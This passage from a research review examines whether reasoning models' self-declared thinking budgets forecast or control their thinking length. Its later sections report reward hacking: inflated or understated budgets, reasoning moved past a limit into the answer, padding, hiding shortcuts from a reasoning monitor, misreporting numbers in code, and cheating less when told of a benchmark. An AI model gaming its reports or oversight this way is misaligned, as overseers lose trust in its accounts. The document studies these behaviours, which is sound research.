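The easiest test, which needs no prefilling, is to run the same question many times on a model that writes its budget before anything else. Random sampling will sometimes produce 600 and sometimes 900. Every run has the same text and activations up to that point, so no feature of the question can explain why the number differs. Any relationship between number and length within a single question is therefore an effect of the number. SelfBudgeter made five attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, so its training logs would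 contain such data. The method fails if the model reasons before it declares a budget, because that reasoning could then affect both the number and the length. It also reveals little about a model that nearly always gives the same number for a question.

Prefilling allows larger changes. A researcher would record the budget the model usually declares for each of, say, 100 questions of varied difficulty, then run the same questions with the declared budgets swapped, shuffled or deleted.

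Swapping means replacing the declared number with a larger or smaller one, such as half, three quarters, one and a half times or twice the usual declaration. These values stay fairly close to what the model would choose, unlike 2,000 on a question that normally takes 400. More extreme values are worth testing too, but with a separate slope fitted to them, so that a weak response to unrealistic numbers doesn't hide a strong response to realistic ones.

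Shuffling gives each question a number that the model declared for a different question, which keeps the set of numbers the same but breaks their link to difficulty. The researcher can then regress the actual thinking length on both the shuffled number and the original declaration. Only the original declaration will predict the length if the number has no effect, and only the shuffled number will if the number sets the length. For the invented model with an intervention slope of 0.19, the slopes would be 0.19 for the shuffled number and 0.81 for the original declaration.

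Deleting the declaration shows whether having one matters at all, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B. For a model trained to always fill in the field, this is the hardest comparison to interpret, because an empty field could change the length just by being unfamiliar.

Each condition needs repeated runs because length varies by chance. Suppose the length of repeated runs on one question has a standard deviation of 300 tokens, and the true intervention slope is 0.2. Raising the declared number by 400 would then add 80 tokens. With ten runs at each number, the standard error of the difference on a single question is 300 × √(2/10), or about 134 tokens, which is larger than the effect. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the standard error to about 13 tokens, which makes the effect clear. Liu and colleagues used three runs per question and condition, averaged within each question first, and estimated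 the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. This avoids treating several runs of one question as independent evidence.

A researcher could also apply the substitution method to the budget field. After SelfBudgeter declares 800 tokens and writes 200, the researcher would change the 800 to 400 and let it continue. If the rest of the response was shorter than it would be with the 800 left in place, the number would still be affecting the length at that point, and an operator could use it to revise a budget partway through a response.

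## Do models hold an internal estimate of length that the declaration could report?

Before they start thinking, reasoning models carry some information about how long they will think, and altering their activations in the right way makes them think for longer or shorter. It is less clear whether this information is an estimate of length or only reflects how hard the question looks. There seems to be no published test of whether a declared budget is based on it.

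A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses. Suppose the activations show that a question is about geometry, and the model's geometry solutions usually take about 1,200 tokens. A probe trained on the model's past solution lengths could predict 1,200 even if the model doesn't represent that number. Another model might use an internal estimate to decide when to stop, but be unable to write it in a budget field. A third might accurately declare 1,200 because it learned in training to give that number for geometry questions, without using an internal estimate. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that an estimate affects the length or that the model can state it.

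### Reading the length from the activations

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether they could predict how long a model would think before it started thinking. They gave reasoning models questions from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, and recorded the activations at the marker that opens the thinking, when the model has read the question but written none of its working. They fitted a linear probe on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and later layers gave better predictions.

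One of these models was the 1.5B model that SelfBudgeter started from, so some information about length was available in that model before it was trained to declare a budget.

The probe's correlation of 0.8 means it accounts for about 64% of the variation in length, but much of that could come from MATH's mix of easy and hard questions. Sheng and colleagues don't appear to have compared the probe with a forecast based on difficulty level alone, so it is unclear how much the activations would add to that forecast.

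Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) did compare their probes with simpler forecasts in *How Much is Left?*, but they mostly tested ordinary chat models, whose responses are much shorter than those of reasoning models. They trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five natural-language datasets and two counting tasks. The table gives the average error of several forecasts of response length for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, all made before the response starts.

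| Forecast | Average error, tokens |
|---|---|
| The dataset's median length every time | 58.7 |
| Regression on the prompt's length and words | 50.5 |
| Probe on the activations | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The probe improved on the constant forecast by 16.4 tokens. The regression on surface features of the prompt, such as its word count, achieved half that gain, 8.2 tokens. The rest of the probe's gain could still come from information about the question rather than the model, because activations also represent things a word count misses, such as how many steps a problem needs. Testing whether a different model's activations predict Llama's lengths would help to distinguish information about the question from information about Llama.

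Across the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the constant forecast. The probe did far better when the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, which practically states the length of the response. For Llama, the error on that task was 5 tokens against 150.

The probes often failed on new kinds of text. Merzouk and colleagues tested probes that predict the tokens remaining at every point in a response. When trained on one natural-language dataset and tested on another, these probes beat the constant forecast in 29 of 44 cases. For Llama, a probe trained on long reasoning problems had an average error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70 for the constant forecast. If the activations held one token count that meant the same thing on every question, probes should transfer better than this, though a badly scaled probe could also fail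 this way.

Merzouk and colleagues left out every response that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed over 30% of Llama's responses on the long reasoning problems. The results therefore can't show whether one could tell from the activations that a response is about to run far too long.

### Why one prompt gives many lengths

The last row of the table shows a limit on how accurate any forecast made before the work begins can be. Merzouk and colleagues ran each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions ten times. On average, a response's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine and by 30.0 tokens from the median of all ten. Responses averaged about 230 tokens, so even a forecaster that knew the typical length for every question would be off by about 13% to 15% of that average.

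The lengths differ because software picks the tokens partly at random. One run begins with "Okay" and another with "First", and they diverge from there.

A few such picks can greatly change how long the reasoning runs. Liu and colleagues, who showed that starting with "Okay" leads to longer reasoning than starting with "First", also kept the first word and changed how the software picked some later tokens. In responses that began with "First", they used the scores the model would have given if the response had begun with "Okay", but only at positions where the two sets of scores differed strongly. This made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and the reverse change shortened it by 53% to 90%. A model declares its budget before any of these picks happen, so it can't take them into account.

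The best number to declare depends on what the user wants it for, even if the model can predict perfectly how often it will use each length. Suppose a model uses 300 tokens in half of its runs on a question and 900 in the other half. Any declaration from 300 to 900 will be wrong by 300 tokens on average. A declaration of 300 or 900 will be exactly right half the time, but no run will fall within 20% of 600. If the user needs a ceiling, the declaration should be 900.

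The probe's error on GSM8K was only 8 to 12 tokens above this limit, so a better reading of the activations could improve the forecast only slightly. The limit disappears if the software always picks the top-scoring token, and it is probably larger for long reasoning, which gives responses more chances to diverge. Merzouk and colleagues measured it only for Llama's short responses.

The limit applies to forecasts, so a declared budget can do better if it also affects the length. The number stays in the context while the software makes its random picks, so a model could respond to an unusually slow start by finishing more briefly. Another test of control is to run one question repeatedly with and without a declared number. If the lengths vary less with the number, it is probably affecting them as well as forecasting them.

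### Estimates that change during the work

A forecast can also improve as the model generates its response. Merzouk and colleagues compared the probe that reads the activations at every token with a countdown that starts with the forecast made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token generated. On GSM8K, the updated forecasts for Llama had an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the updated forecasts were better by more than one token in 13 and worse by more than one token in five.

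The probe's estimate of the remaining length changed most clearly when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. In Qwen3-4B's responses to GSM8K questions, the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average at that word, but fell by 0.7 at comparable points without it. In one long response, it jumped from 71 tokens to 277, although about 800 remained.

That jump may reflect an increase in the model's internal estimate of how much work remains, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before a lot of text. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is correct. They also had only 55 examples of the word, all in responses where the probe performed badly.

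### When only the work reveals the length

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much weaker evidence than Sheng and colleagues did that models estimate the length of their reasoning early. They trained probes to predict the total length of the reasoning from the activations at its first few tokens, using 12 tasks ranging from arithmetic to general knowledge. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7B model they had trained on these tasks, which they expected to plan better because its reasoning was shorter and more settled. For both models, the correlations between predicted and actual length were unstable across tasks and often low.

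The 7B model seemed to plan well on two tasks, Parity and Subsum. In Parity, the model determines whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. In Subsum, it finds the largest sum that part of a list can produce. The model works through the input item by item in both tasks, so longer inputs lead to longer reasoning, and a probe only has to detect input length to predict reasoning length.

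A third task, Cycle, removes this shortcut. The model receives a list of one-way links between points and must decide whether two of the points lie on the same loop. The length of the reasoning depends on how many links separate the two points, which the model can discover only by following them. The probe predicted the length poorly on this task.

Probes for the final answer also failed to detect it early. On Parity, they did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability they assigned to the right answer jumped from about 0.5 to over 0.9. If the model had already worked out the answer internally and was only writing up the steps, the probes should have detected it sooner.

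The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The wording of a MATH question often shows how hard it is, so a forecast of length can succeed without any plan of the steps. The wording of a Cycle question doesn't show how far apart the points are. Xu and colleagues also seem to have trained each probe on all 12 tasks together, which may have been harder than fitting one to MATH alone. The difference between the tasks matters because a model could declare sensible budgets for familiar maths problems and still be unable to predict how long a search or a debugging task will take.

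### Does the model use the information?

Sheng and colleagues tested whether the information they had read from the model's activations affects how long it thinks. They averaged the activations for each difficulty level in MATH, then subtracted the easiest level's average from each of the other four. The four resulting directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. At harder levels, the activations had moved further in that direction, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking tokens the model used.

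The researchers then steered the models by adding or subtracting this direction. Subtracting it shortened the thinking and generally lowered accuracy. Adding it lengthened the thinking and sometimes raised accuracy, for instance from 50.4% to 55.0% for a 7B model on AIME 2024. The final answers stayed about the same length, so the change was specific to the thinking.

Subtracting the direction also raised the score of the marker that ends the thinking, and adding it lowered that score. The effect on this marker was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens or on the token that ends the whole response. Such a direction could therefore control length just by making stopping slightly more or less likely at each step, without a plan of the solution or a count of tokens.

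This is good evidence that the direction can change the length, but the direction may not represent length. Sheng and colleagues built it by comparing hard questions with easy ones, so adding it may make the model treat the question as harder. The model could then think for longer without estimating a number of tokens. It could decide when to stop as it works, as a person might spend longer on a hard crossword without first deciding on 40 minutes.

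Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction taken from their length probe, not from difficulty labels. Steering in one layer varied the average response on GSM8K from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. They chose that layer after trying three. The other two gave erratic results, and in one of them a moderate push towards longer responses made the responses shorter. The researchers didn't measure accuracy or compare the effect with that of a random direction, so part of the change could come from disturbing the model in general.

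Neither experiment shows that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it. As Merzouk and colleagues put it, "usability is not use". A stronger test would be to take a question that normally needs 200 tokens and one that needs 400, and swap only the part of their unsteered activations that lies along the probe's direction. If the lengths moved towards each other, the model would be using that information in ordinary work.

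### Can the model put it into words?

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to contain the only published comparison between a model's stated length and a probe's estimate. The researchers trained probes, which were small neural networks, to predict response length from the activations at the end of a prompt. For chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. The researchers also asked the models to estimate the lengths themselves. The estimates from base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths, and those from most of the chat models were only slightly better.

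A rank correlation depends only on the order of the estimates, so a wrong scale can't explain the models' poor results. Their estimates didn't reliably rank the responses by length, although their activations contained information about which would be longer. The comparison favours the probes, however, because they learned from measured lengths and the models had no training in reporting theirs. The test also covered ordinary chat responses rather than thinking tokens, and the models weren't setting a budget that they then had to follow.

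Budget training might supply the missing connection between a model's internal estimate of length and the budget it declares. When SelfBudgeter learns to write a number that matches the length of a solution, it has to turn its activations into a length, as a probe does. In fine-tuning, though, the numbers described the length of solutions the model hadn't written, and in reinforcement learning it could also earn the reward by adjusting the length of its solution to match the number.

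Training can improve what models report about themselves in at least one other area. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which two models reported how heavily they weighted different attributes when making choices. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that explained the models' choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on unfamiliar kinds of choice. But a thinking budget has to change with every question, while a weighting stays the same across many choices, and a model could learn to report a weighting without access to its processing on any one question.

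An accurate declaration wouldn't prove that the model had read its own internal estimate, either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes introspection from self-modelling, in which a model predicts its own behaviour well by applying the same learned concepts that produce it. A model that has learned to associate geometry with 1,200 tokens would be self-modelling, and its declaration would miss anything unusual that its activations revealed about the particular question.

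A researcher could test whether SelfBudgeter's declared budget reports an internal estimate by recording the model's activations just before it writes the budget and training a probe on them to predict the actual length. If the probe predicted the length better than the declared number did, the model would have had information that the declaration left out. The researcher could then steer along the probe's direction while the model writes the number, stopping before the solution begins. If the number changed, that would show that the declaration depends on that direction. The researcher could also compare the solution with one that followed the same number written without steering, to see whether steering affected the solution other than through the number.

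### Training a model to count its own words

A model might also follow a budget better if it could tell how much it had already written. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do this while also training them to write a requested number of words. During reinforcement learning, each model wrote responses to requests for between 10 and 4,000 words. Software then showed it some of its own responses, asked how many words they contained, and trained it on the correct count. Even a response of the wrong length was useful for this training, because its actual length was still a correct answer to the counting question.

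Counting practice alone barely changed scores on a benchmark of length instructions. Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. Counting practice helped when it was followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the right length. Across four models, this sequence scored an average of 3.9 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. Doing both kinds of training together worked better still. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.8 before training, 70.9 with reinforcement learning alone and 80.6 with the combined method.

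So a model can learn what a length is without learning to act on it, and training with a reward can then teach it to use that knowledge. This may be relevant to SelfBudgeter, whose training did not include counting what it had written. But counting finished text is easier than predicting the length of unwritten text, and Zhang and colleagues measured words in whole responses written to a requested length, not thinking tokens under a self-declared budget.

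They also report that a probe could predict the length of the response from the first token more accurately after their training, which they interpret as better planning. But if the test prompts stated a target length, as the training prompts did, the probe could simply be reading that target from the activations, and the target predicts the length better once the model follows it closely. Merzouk and colleagues' probe had the same advantage on the countdown task.

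### Irrelevant context makes models stop sooner

A model can correctly estimate how much thinking a question needs and still be wrong about how much it will do, because other text in the context affects the length. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and with irrelevant material, such as passages from Shakespeare or an earlier exchange about a different problem. The models almost always thought for less time with the extra material. The largest drop was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after an unrelated exchange. On olympiad-level maths problems, adding Shakespeare cut Qwen3.5-27B's average from 28,771 thinking tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. If the model had declared its usual 28,771 tokens, its adherence error would have been −0.43.

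The models mostly reasoned for nearly as long as before to reach a first answer, but they checked it less. For Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare passages shortened the reasoning up to the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. The model's written reasoning mentioned the passages only briefly, to dismiss them as irrelevant.

Rodionov and colleagues took Qwen3-32B's nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its thinking within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. Since the earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, the difference shows that the irrelevant text was still affecting when the model stopped.

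In most of these tests the irrelevant text came before the model started thinking, so an internal estimate could in principle have accounted for it. Nobody seems to have checked whether a probe's estimate or a declared budget also falls when the thinking gets shorter. The problem is harder for a coding agent that declares a budget at the start, because the long files and error messages it reads afterward change the context.

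Asking for more effort didn't stop irrelevant text from shortening a model's thinking. A prompt that demanded maximum effort made GPT-OSS-120B think about 14% longer with or without the irrelevant text, but the text still halved its thinking. Fine-tuning on examples with irrelevant material worked better. Before fine-tuning, 16,000 tokens of unrelated conversation cut a 7B Olmo model's thinking from 2,671 tokens to 1,781. After fine-tuning, the same amount of conversation cut it only from 2,869 to 2,674, although accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 94.5%.

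## How can a declared budget be gamed?

Training can teach a model to state whatever budget earns the most reward, even if the number doesn't match its work, as happened with SelfBudgeter. In related experiments, models got around a thinking limit by thinking in a part of the response that the limit didn't cover. Both are cases of reward hacking, earning a high training reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. There seems to be no evidence that a model has deliberately misstated a thinking budget, but nobody appears to have tested for it.

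### Inflated budgets in SelfBudgeter

Li and colleagues trained a version of SelfBudgeter with a fixed tolerance of 0.5, so a response could be up to 50% shorter or longer than its declared budget and still earn a bonus for matching. The model first learned to declare budgets close to its response lengths. Later in training it declared larger budgets, and its responses were nearly 50% shorter than declared, which still earned the bonus.

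A tight fixed tolerance caused a different problem. The declared budget quickly converged to the response length, which Li and colleagues say kept the model from learning a good budgeting strategy. Such a budget accurately predicts response length but doesn't necessarily control it.

Li and colleagues don't calculate how far the budgets should inflate, but it follows from their published reward formula. The reward for a correct answer is highest when the response is shorter than the budget by exactly the tolerance, a, expressed as a fraction of the budget. For a response of fixed length L, the best declaration is therefore L / (1 − a), which is twice the true length at a tolerance of 0.5. The table gives the calculated rewards for a 400-token response at this tolerance, before any budget penalty.

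| Declared budget | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 267 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 600 | 0.97 | −0.47 |
| 800 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 820 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

For a correct 400-token response, declaring 400 tokens earns 0.75 and declaring 800 earns 1.00. If the answer is wrong, understating the budget earns more, because the formula then gives higher scores to responses that run over budget. The best declaration in that case is L / (1 + a), or 267 tokens.

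The model has to declare its budget before it answers, so the best budget to declare depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Above a 50% chance, it is best to overstate the budget as far as the tolerance allows, and below 50%, to understate it as far as allowed. With an 80% chance, declaring 800 earns 0.70 on average and declaring 400 earns 0.55. With a 20% chance, declaring 267 earns 0.10 on average and declaring 400 earns −0.05.

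Understating the budget is worse than inflating it for an operator who treats it as a ceiling, because understating leads to overruns while inflating only wastes reserved capacity. The formula encourages understating on the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. Li and colleagues report only inflation, but they could look for understating by comparing actual lengths with declared budgets separately for right and wrong answers.

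One limit on the inflation is the sharp drop in reward just past the best declaration, from 1.00 at 800 tokens to 0.50 at 820. If the model's length on a question is equally likely to be 300 or 500 tokens, declaring 800 is too risky, because a 300-token response would fall outside the tolerance. The best declaration is then 600, 50% above the average length instead of 100%.

The other limit is the 0.4 penalty for declaring more tokens than the original model used on a problem it solved. If the original model needed 600 tokens, declaring 800 earns only 0.60 for a correct answer, and the best declaration is 600. However, the original model used so many tokens that a trained model could probably still declare far more than it needed without a penalty. The original averaged 2,865 tokens on GSM8K, while one version trained with a tolerance of 0.5 averaged 521, so that version could usually have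 doubled its budgets without being penalized.

The match rate that Li and colleagues report doesn't reveal this inflation. Because it allows a 50% band, a model that doubled every budget would score 100%, the same as a perfectly accurate model. Versions trained on GSM8K solutions with a tolerance of 0.5 matched on about 97% of problems, which could reflect either accurate or inflated budgets.

### Shrinking the tolerance

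To limit overstatement, Li and colleagues steadily lowered the tolerance from 6 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, a model earns the most for a correct answer by declaring only about 11% more tokens than it uses, since 1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11. For a 400-token response, that is a declaration of 444.

The formula L / (1 − a) applies only once the tolerance is below 1, which on this schedule is about the last 15% of training. Before that, no overstatement is large enough to fall outside the tolerance, so only the budget penalty discourages overstating. But the gain from overstating is small at first. At a tolerance of 6, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.75 with an accurate declaration and no more than 0.81 with even an enormous overstatement. The possible gain grows as the tolerance approaches 1, and large overstatements stop increasing the reward only in the last part of training.

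The researchers compared this linear schedule with a fixed tolerance of 0.2 and with a cosine schedule, which also falls from 6 to 0.1 but is below 1 for about a quarter of training.

| Tolerance | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 79.9%, 709 tokens | 73.1%, 1,016 tokens | 10.0%, 1,546 tokens |
| Cosine schedule | 83.2%, 1,149 tokens | 75.9%, 1,769 tokens | 17.8%, 2,366 tokens |
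| Linear schedule | 84.1%, 1,232 tokens | 78.5%, 2,327 tokens | 21.1%, 4,288 tokens |

Models that spent more of their training with a tight tolerance gave shorter, less accurate responses. So the linear schedule avoided this loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues don't report how the final model's lengths compared with its budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how well the schedule corrected the inflation.

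A model has an incentive to overstate its budget because the reward for a correct answer is highest when the response is shorter than the budget. If the reward peaked at the budget itself, the model would always do best to declare the actual length of a given response, but a model that had declared too much would still gain by padding its response.

### Reasoning moved into the answer

If a limit covers only the thinking section, a model can meet it by continuing to think in the answer. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening while training small models to reason briefly enough to run on a phone. Early attempts penalized only the tokens in the thinking section, and the model soon learned to end that section early and continue its long reasoning in the final answer.

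Bondarenko and colleagues fixed this by counting the whole response toward the budget. The prompt gave a budget of between 1,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the reward for a correct answer fell gradually from 1 to 0 as the total length rose through a window around that budget. With a window of 20% either side of 1,000 tokens, a correct response would earn the full reward up to 800 tokens, half at 1,000 and nothing from 1,200. They report that this stopped the evasion, but they give no figures for how common it was before or after.

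The budgets in that experiment came from the prompt, but a self-declared budget for thinking alone would have the same weakness. A model could declare 800 thinking tokens, write the end marker after 790, and then reason for another 2,000 tokens in the answer. Its adherence error would be about −0.01. SelfBudgeter's budget covers the whole solution, so reasoning moved into the answer would still count against it.

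*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Some developers train models to choose between thinking first and answering directly, and give a correct direct answer a higher reward. A response counts as direct if it begins with the marker that ends the thinking, which amounts to declaring a thinking budget of zero. Gan and colleagues tested one such model, AutoThink, at an early stage of training on AIME 2024. Its "direct" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses that openly used thinking. Training had evidently taught the model to begin with the marker that could earn the higher reward and still reason at length.

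One existing remedy was to set the same maximum length for every direct response, but this works poorly because a direct solution to a hard problem can be longer than the thinking for an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the text after the thinking in responses where the model had thought first. If that text averaged 400 tokens, the limit was 800. A correct direct response within the limit earned 2, a wrong one −1, and any direct response over the limit −2. A response that used thinking earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

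With this method, fewer than 10% of direct responses contained disguised thinking on every benchmark tested. The method relies on the model keeping its reasoning out of the answer when it thinks first. If the model also reasoned in those answers, the limit would rise with their length.

Another approach is to penalize words that usually accompany reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose direct answers contained unwanted reasoning. Its developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Maths responses averaged 7.3 of these words in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the run with it. The words' frequency fell by a smaller factor, from 0.75 to 0.21 per 1,000 characters, which implies that the responses were also roughly 70% shorter. The penalty therefore probably removed much of the reasoning, rather than only teaching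 the model to reason in other words.

An agent has more ways to do work that its budget doesn't count. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a run in which a research agent found a way to use a language model without the cost counting against its budget, and the researchers stopped the run. A model may also do some computation that leaves no visible tokens, which a token budget wouldn't cover.

### When training changes the words more than the behaviour

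Google accidentally tested what happens when training penalizes a model's statements about its work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts (passing a task's checks without properly solving it) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model.

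Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a good guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

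SelfBudgeter's inflation is similar in that the reward depended partly on text the model wrote, and the model could raise its reward by changing that text without changing the work. The parallel is closest for a penalty on the declared number alone. Li and colleagues trained one version with the budget penalty but without the reward for matching the budget. Compared with a version that had neither, its responses were the same length on GSM8K, 4% shorter on MATH500 and 35% shorter on AIME. So the penalty didn't change the length on easy problems, but it may have shortened the work on hard ones. Li and colleagues don't report what budgets this version declared, so we can't tell whether the numbers fell more than the lengths did.

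The parallel is weaker in other ways. A declared budget comes before the work and can influence it, as the prefilling results for SelfBudgeter suggest. An inflated budget is also much easier to catch than an unmentioned shortcut, provided that someone compares it with the number of tokens used. Software can count the tokens, but someone has to examine the solution to find a shortcut.

Training can make what a model says stop matching what it does, even when no penalty targets what it says. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to cheat on their training tasks. They still did so when the researchers added a common penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, but their written reasoning then described genuine attempts to solve the task.

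### Padding and altered budgets

Padding means writing extra text to reach a number. A reward that penalizes undershoots gives the model an incentive to pad, and L1's reward does this for requested budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that it pushes the model towards the requested length even when fewer tokens would be enough. If a problem needs 300 tokens and the request is for 2,000, a correct response earns 0.49 if it stops at 300 and 1 if it fills the budget.

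SelfBudgeter's reward can also encourage padding. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the model declares 800 tokens, then finds a correct solution in 500. If it stops there, its reward is 0.5, but another 140 tokens of any text would raise it to 1.

There is little direct evidence that models pad to meet a budget. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, warns that a model rewarded for reaching an exact token count "can fill the budget with repetition", but it offers this as a reason for a design choice and reports no measurement. In SelfBudgeter, training mostly removed filler rather than adding it, although Li and colleagues don't describe what the model wrote when they prefilled a budget far above its usual length.

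Long responses to easy questions don't prove that a model is padding to meet its declared budget. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning had no declared budget, yet its responses kept growing until they filled the available space, even on simple questions it already answered correctly. The paper attributes this partly to a training calculation that gave longer responses more weight.

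Anyone other than the model who can write in the budget field can also change how long SelfBudgeter works, as Li and colleagues did by prefilling it. A company that charges by the token could raise the number to sell more tokens, or lower it to save computing capacity, which would make answers less thorough. A user who saw only the finished response could not tell who wrote the number. Text elsewhere in the context, such as a web page the model reads before declaring its budget, might also influence the number it chooses. These are possibilities rather than reported incidents, and the effect would be limited because SelfBudgeter responds only moderately to prefilled numbers.

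### Is the model misstating its budget on purpose?

Training can explain SelfBudgeter's inflated budgets without assuming that the model accurately estimated its response length and deliberately declared a different one. Declared budgets varied by chance during training. For questions the model usually solved, higher budgets tended to receive more reward, so each update made them more likely. The reward formula predicts both the direction of the inflation that Li and colleagues saw and the edge of the range near which the responses fell.

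Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to SelfBudgeter's training might show whether the matching reward accounts for all of the inflation.

To misstate its budget deliberately, a model would need some estimate of how long it was going to think, and it would have to declare a different number for the effect that number would have. Reasoning in which the model states this intention would be one kind of evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found similar reasoning in a frontier model that was cheating on programming tasks. The model often wrote out its intention to subvert the task, and another language model could reliably flag it.

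No published work seems to report such reasoning about a thinking budget. That isn't very reassuring, because SelfBudgeter writes its budget before anything else and so has nowhere to state a plan for the number. A model that reasoned before declaring would leave more evidence, unless it could keep the plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found in March 2026 that frontier models had little control of this kind over their reasoning. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and Cheng notes that Gemini models have more of it than OpenAI's. In any case, stating a false budget is much easier than controlling pages of reasoning, because it takes only one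 wrong number.

The nearest evidence from a current model concerns finished work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports tests, described as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The differences affected what the code did, and peralice calls this lying. The tests show that a capable model can misreport numbers that anyone could check, but a budget is a forecast, which can turn out wrong even if the model had no better information when it made it.

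The same post suggests that a test of budgets might not reflect ordinary use. On one task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A model that responds to such cues might keep to its declared budgets more closely when someone appears to be measuring them.

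A researcher could test for deliberate misstatement by telling the model in some runs that requests with large budgets will wait in a queue, and in others that they will get priority. If the declared number changed but the length of the work didn't, the model would be adjusting its statement to the consequences. A probe could then show whether the model still had information about the true length when it wrote the number. A positive result wouldn't rule out a habit learned in training, but it would be much stronger evidence of deliberate misstatement than inflated budgets alone.

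## Does the number of thinking tokens measure the computation done?

For a single model, the number of thinking tokens is a good measure of how much computation the thinking took and how much it cost. It is only a rough measure of how long the user waits, and a poor measure of how much the model worked out. Even if a model kept exactly to its stated budget, the number wouldn't show how hard a problem it could solve within that budget or how carefully it checked the answer.

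### One token, one pass through the network

Generating a token normally takes one pass through the network. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) uses the common approximation that a pass takes 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 16 billion operations per token, so 800 thinking tokens take about 12.8 trillion. The approximation leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens, which grows as the context gets longer.

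Thinking tokens also account for most of the cost. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), they made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share was 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at extra-high effort. A limit on thinking tokens therefore limits most of the cost on questions like these, but less of it for a coding agent, whose growing history adds to the cost.

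Token counts are harder to compare between models. Models split text differently, but the effect is minor. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) found that token counts for the same prompt differed by less than 9%. The computation per token varies much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so one of its tokens takes less than half as much arithmetic as one from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

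Even within one model, some tokens may take more computation than others. Raschka describes "looped transformers", which pass a token through the same layers several times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs every token through its 22 layers twice, which takes about as much computation as 44 ordinary layers. A 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions uses a small trained component to send some tokens through the shared layers once and others two or three times. Two 800-token responses from such a model could take quite different amounts of computation.

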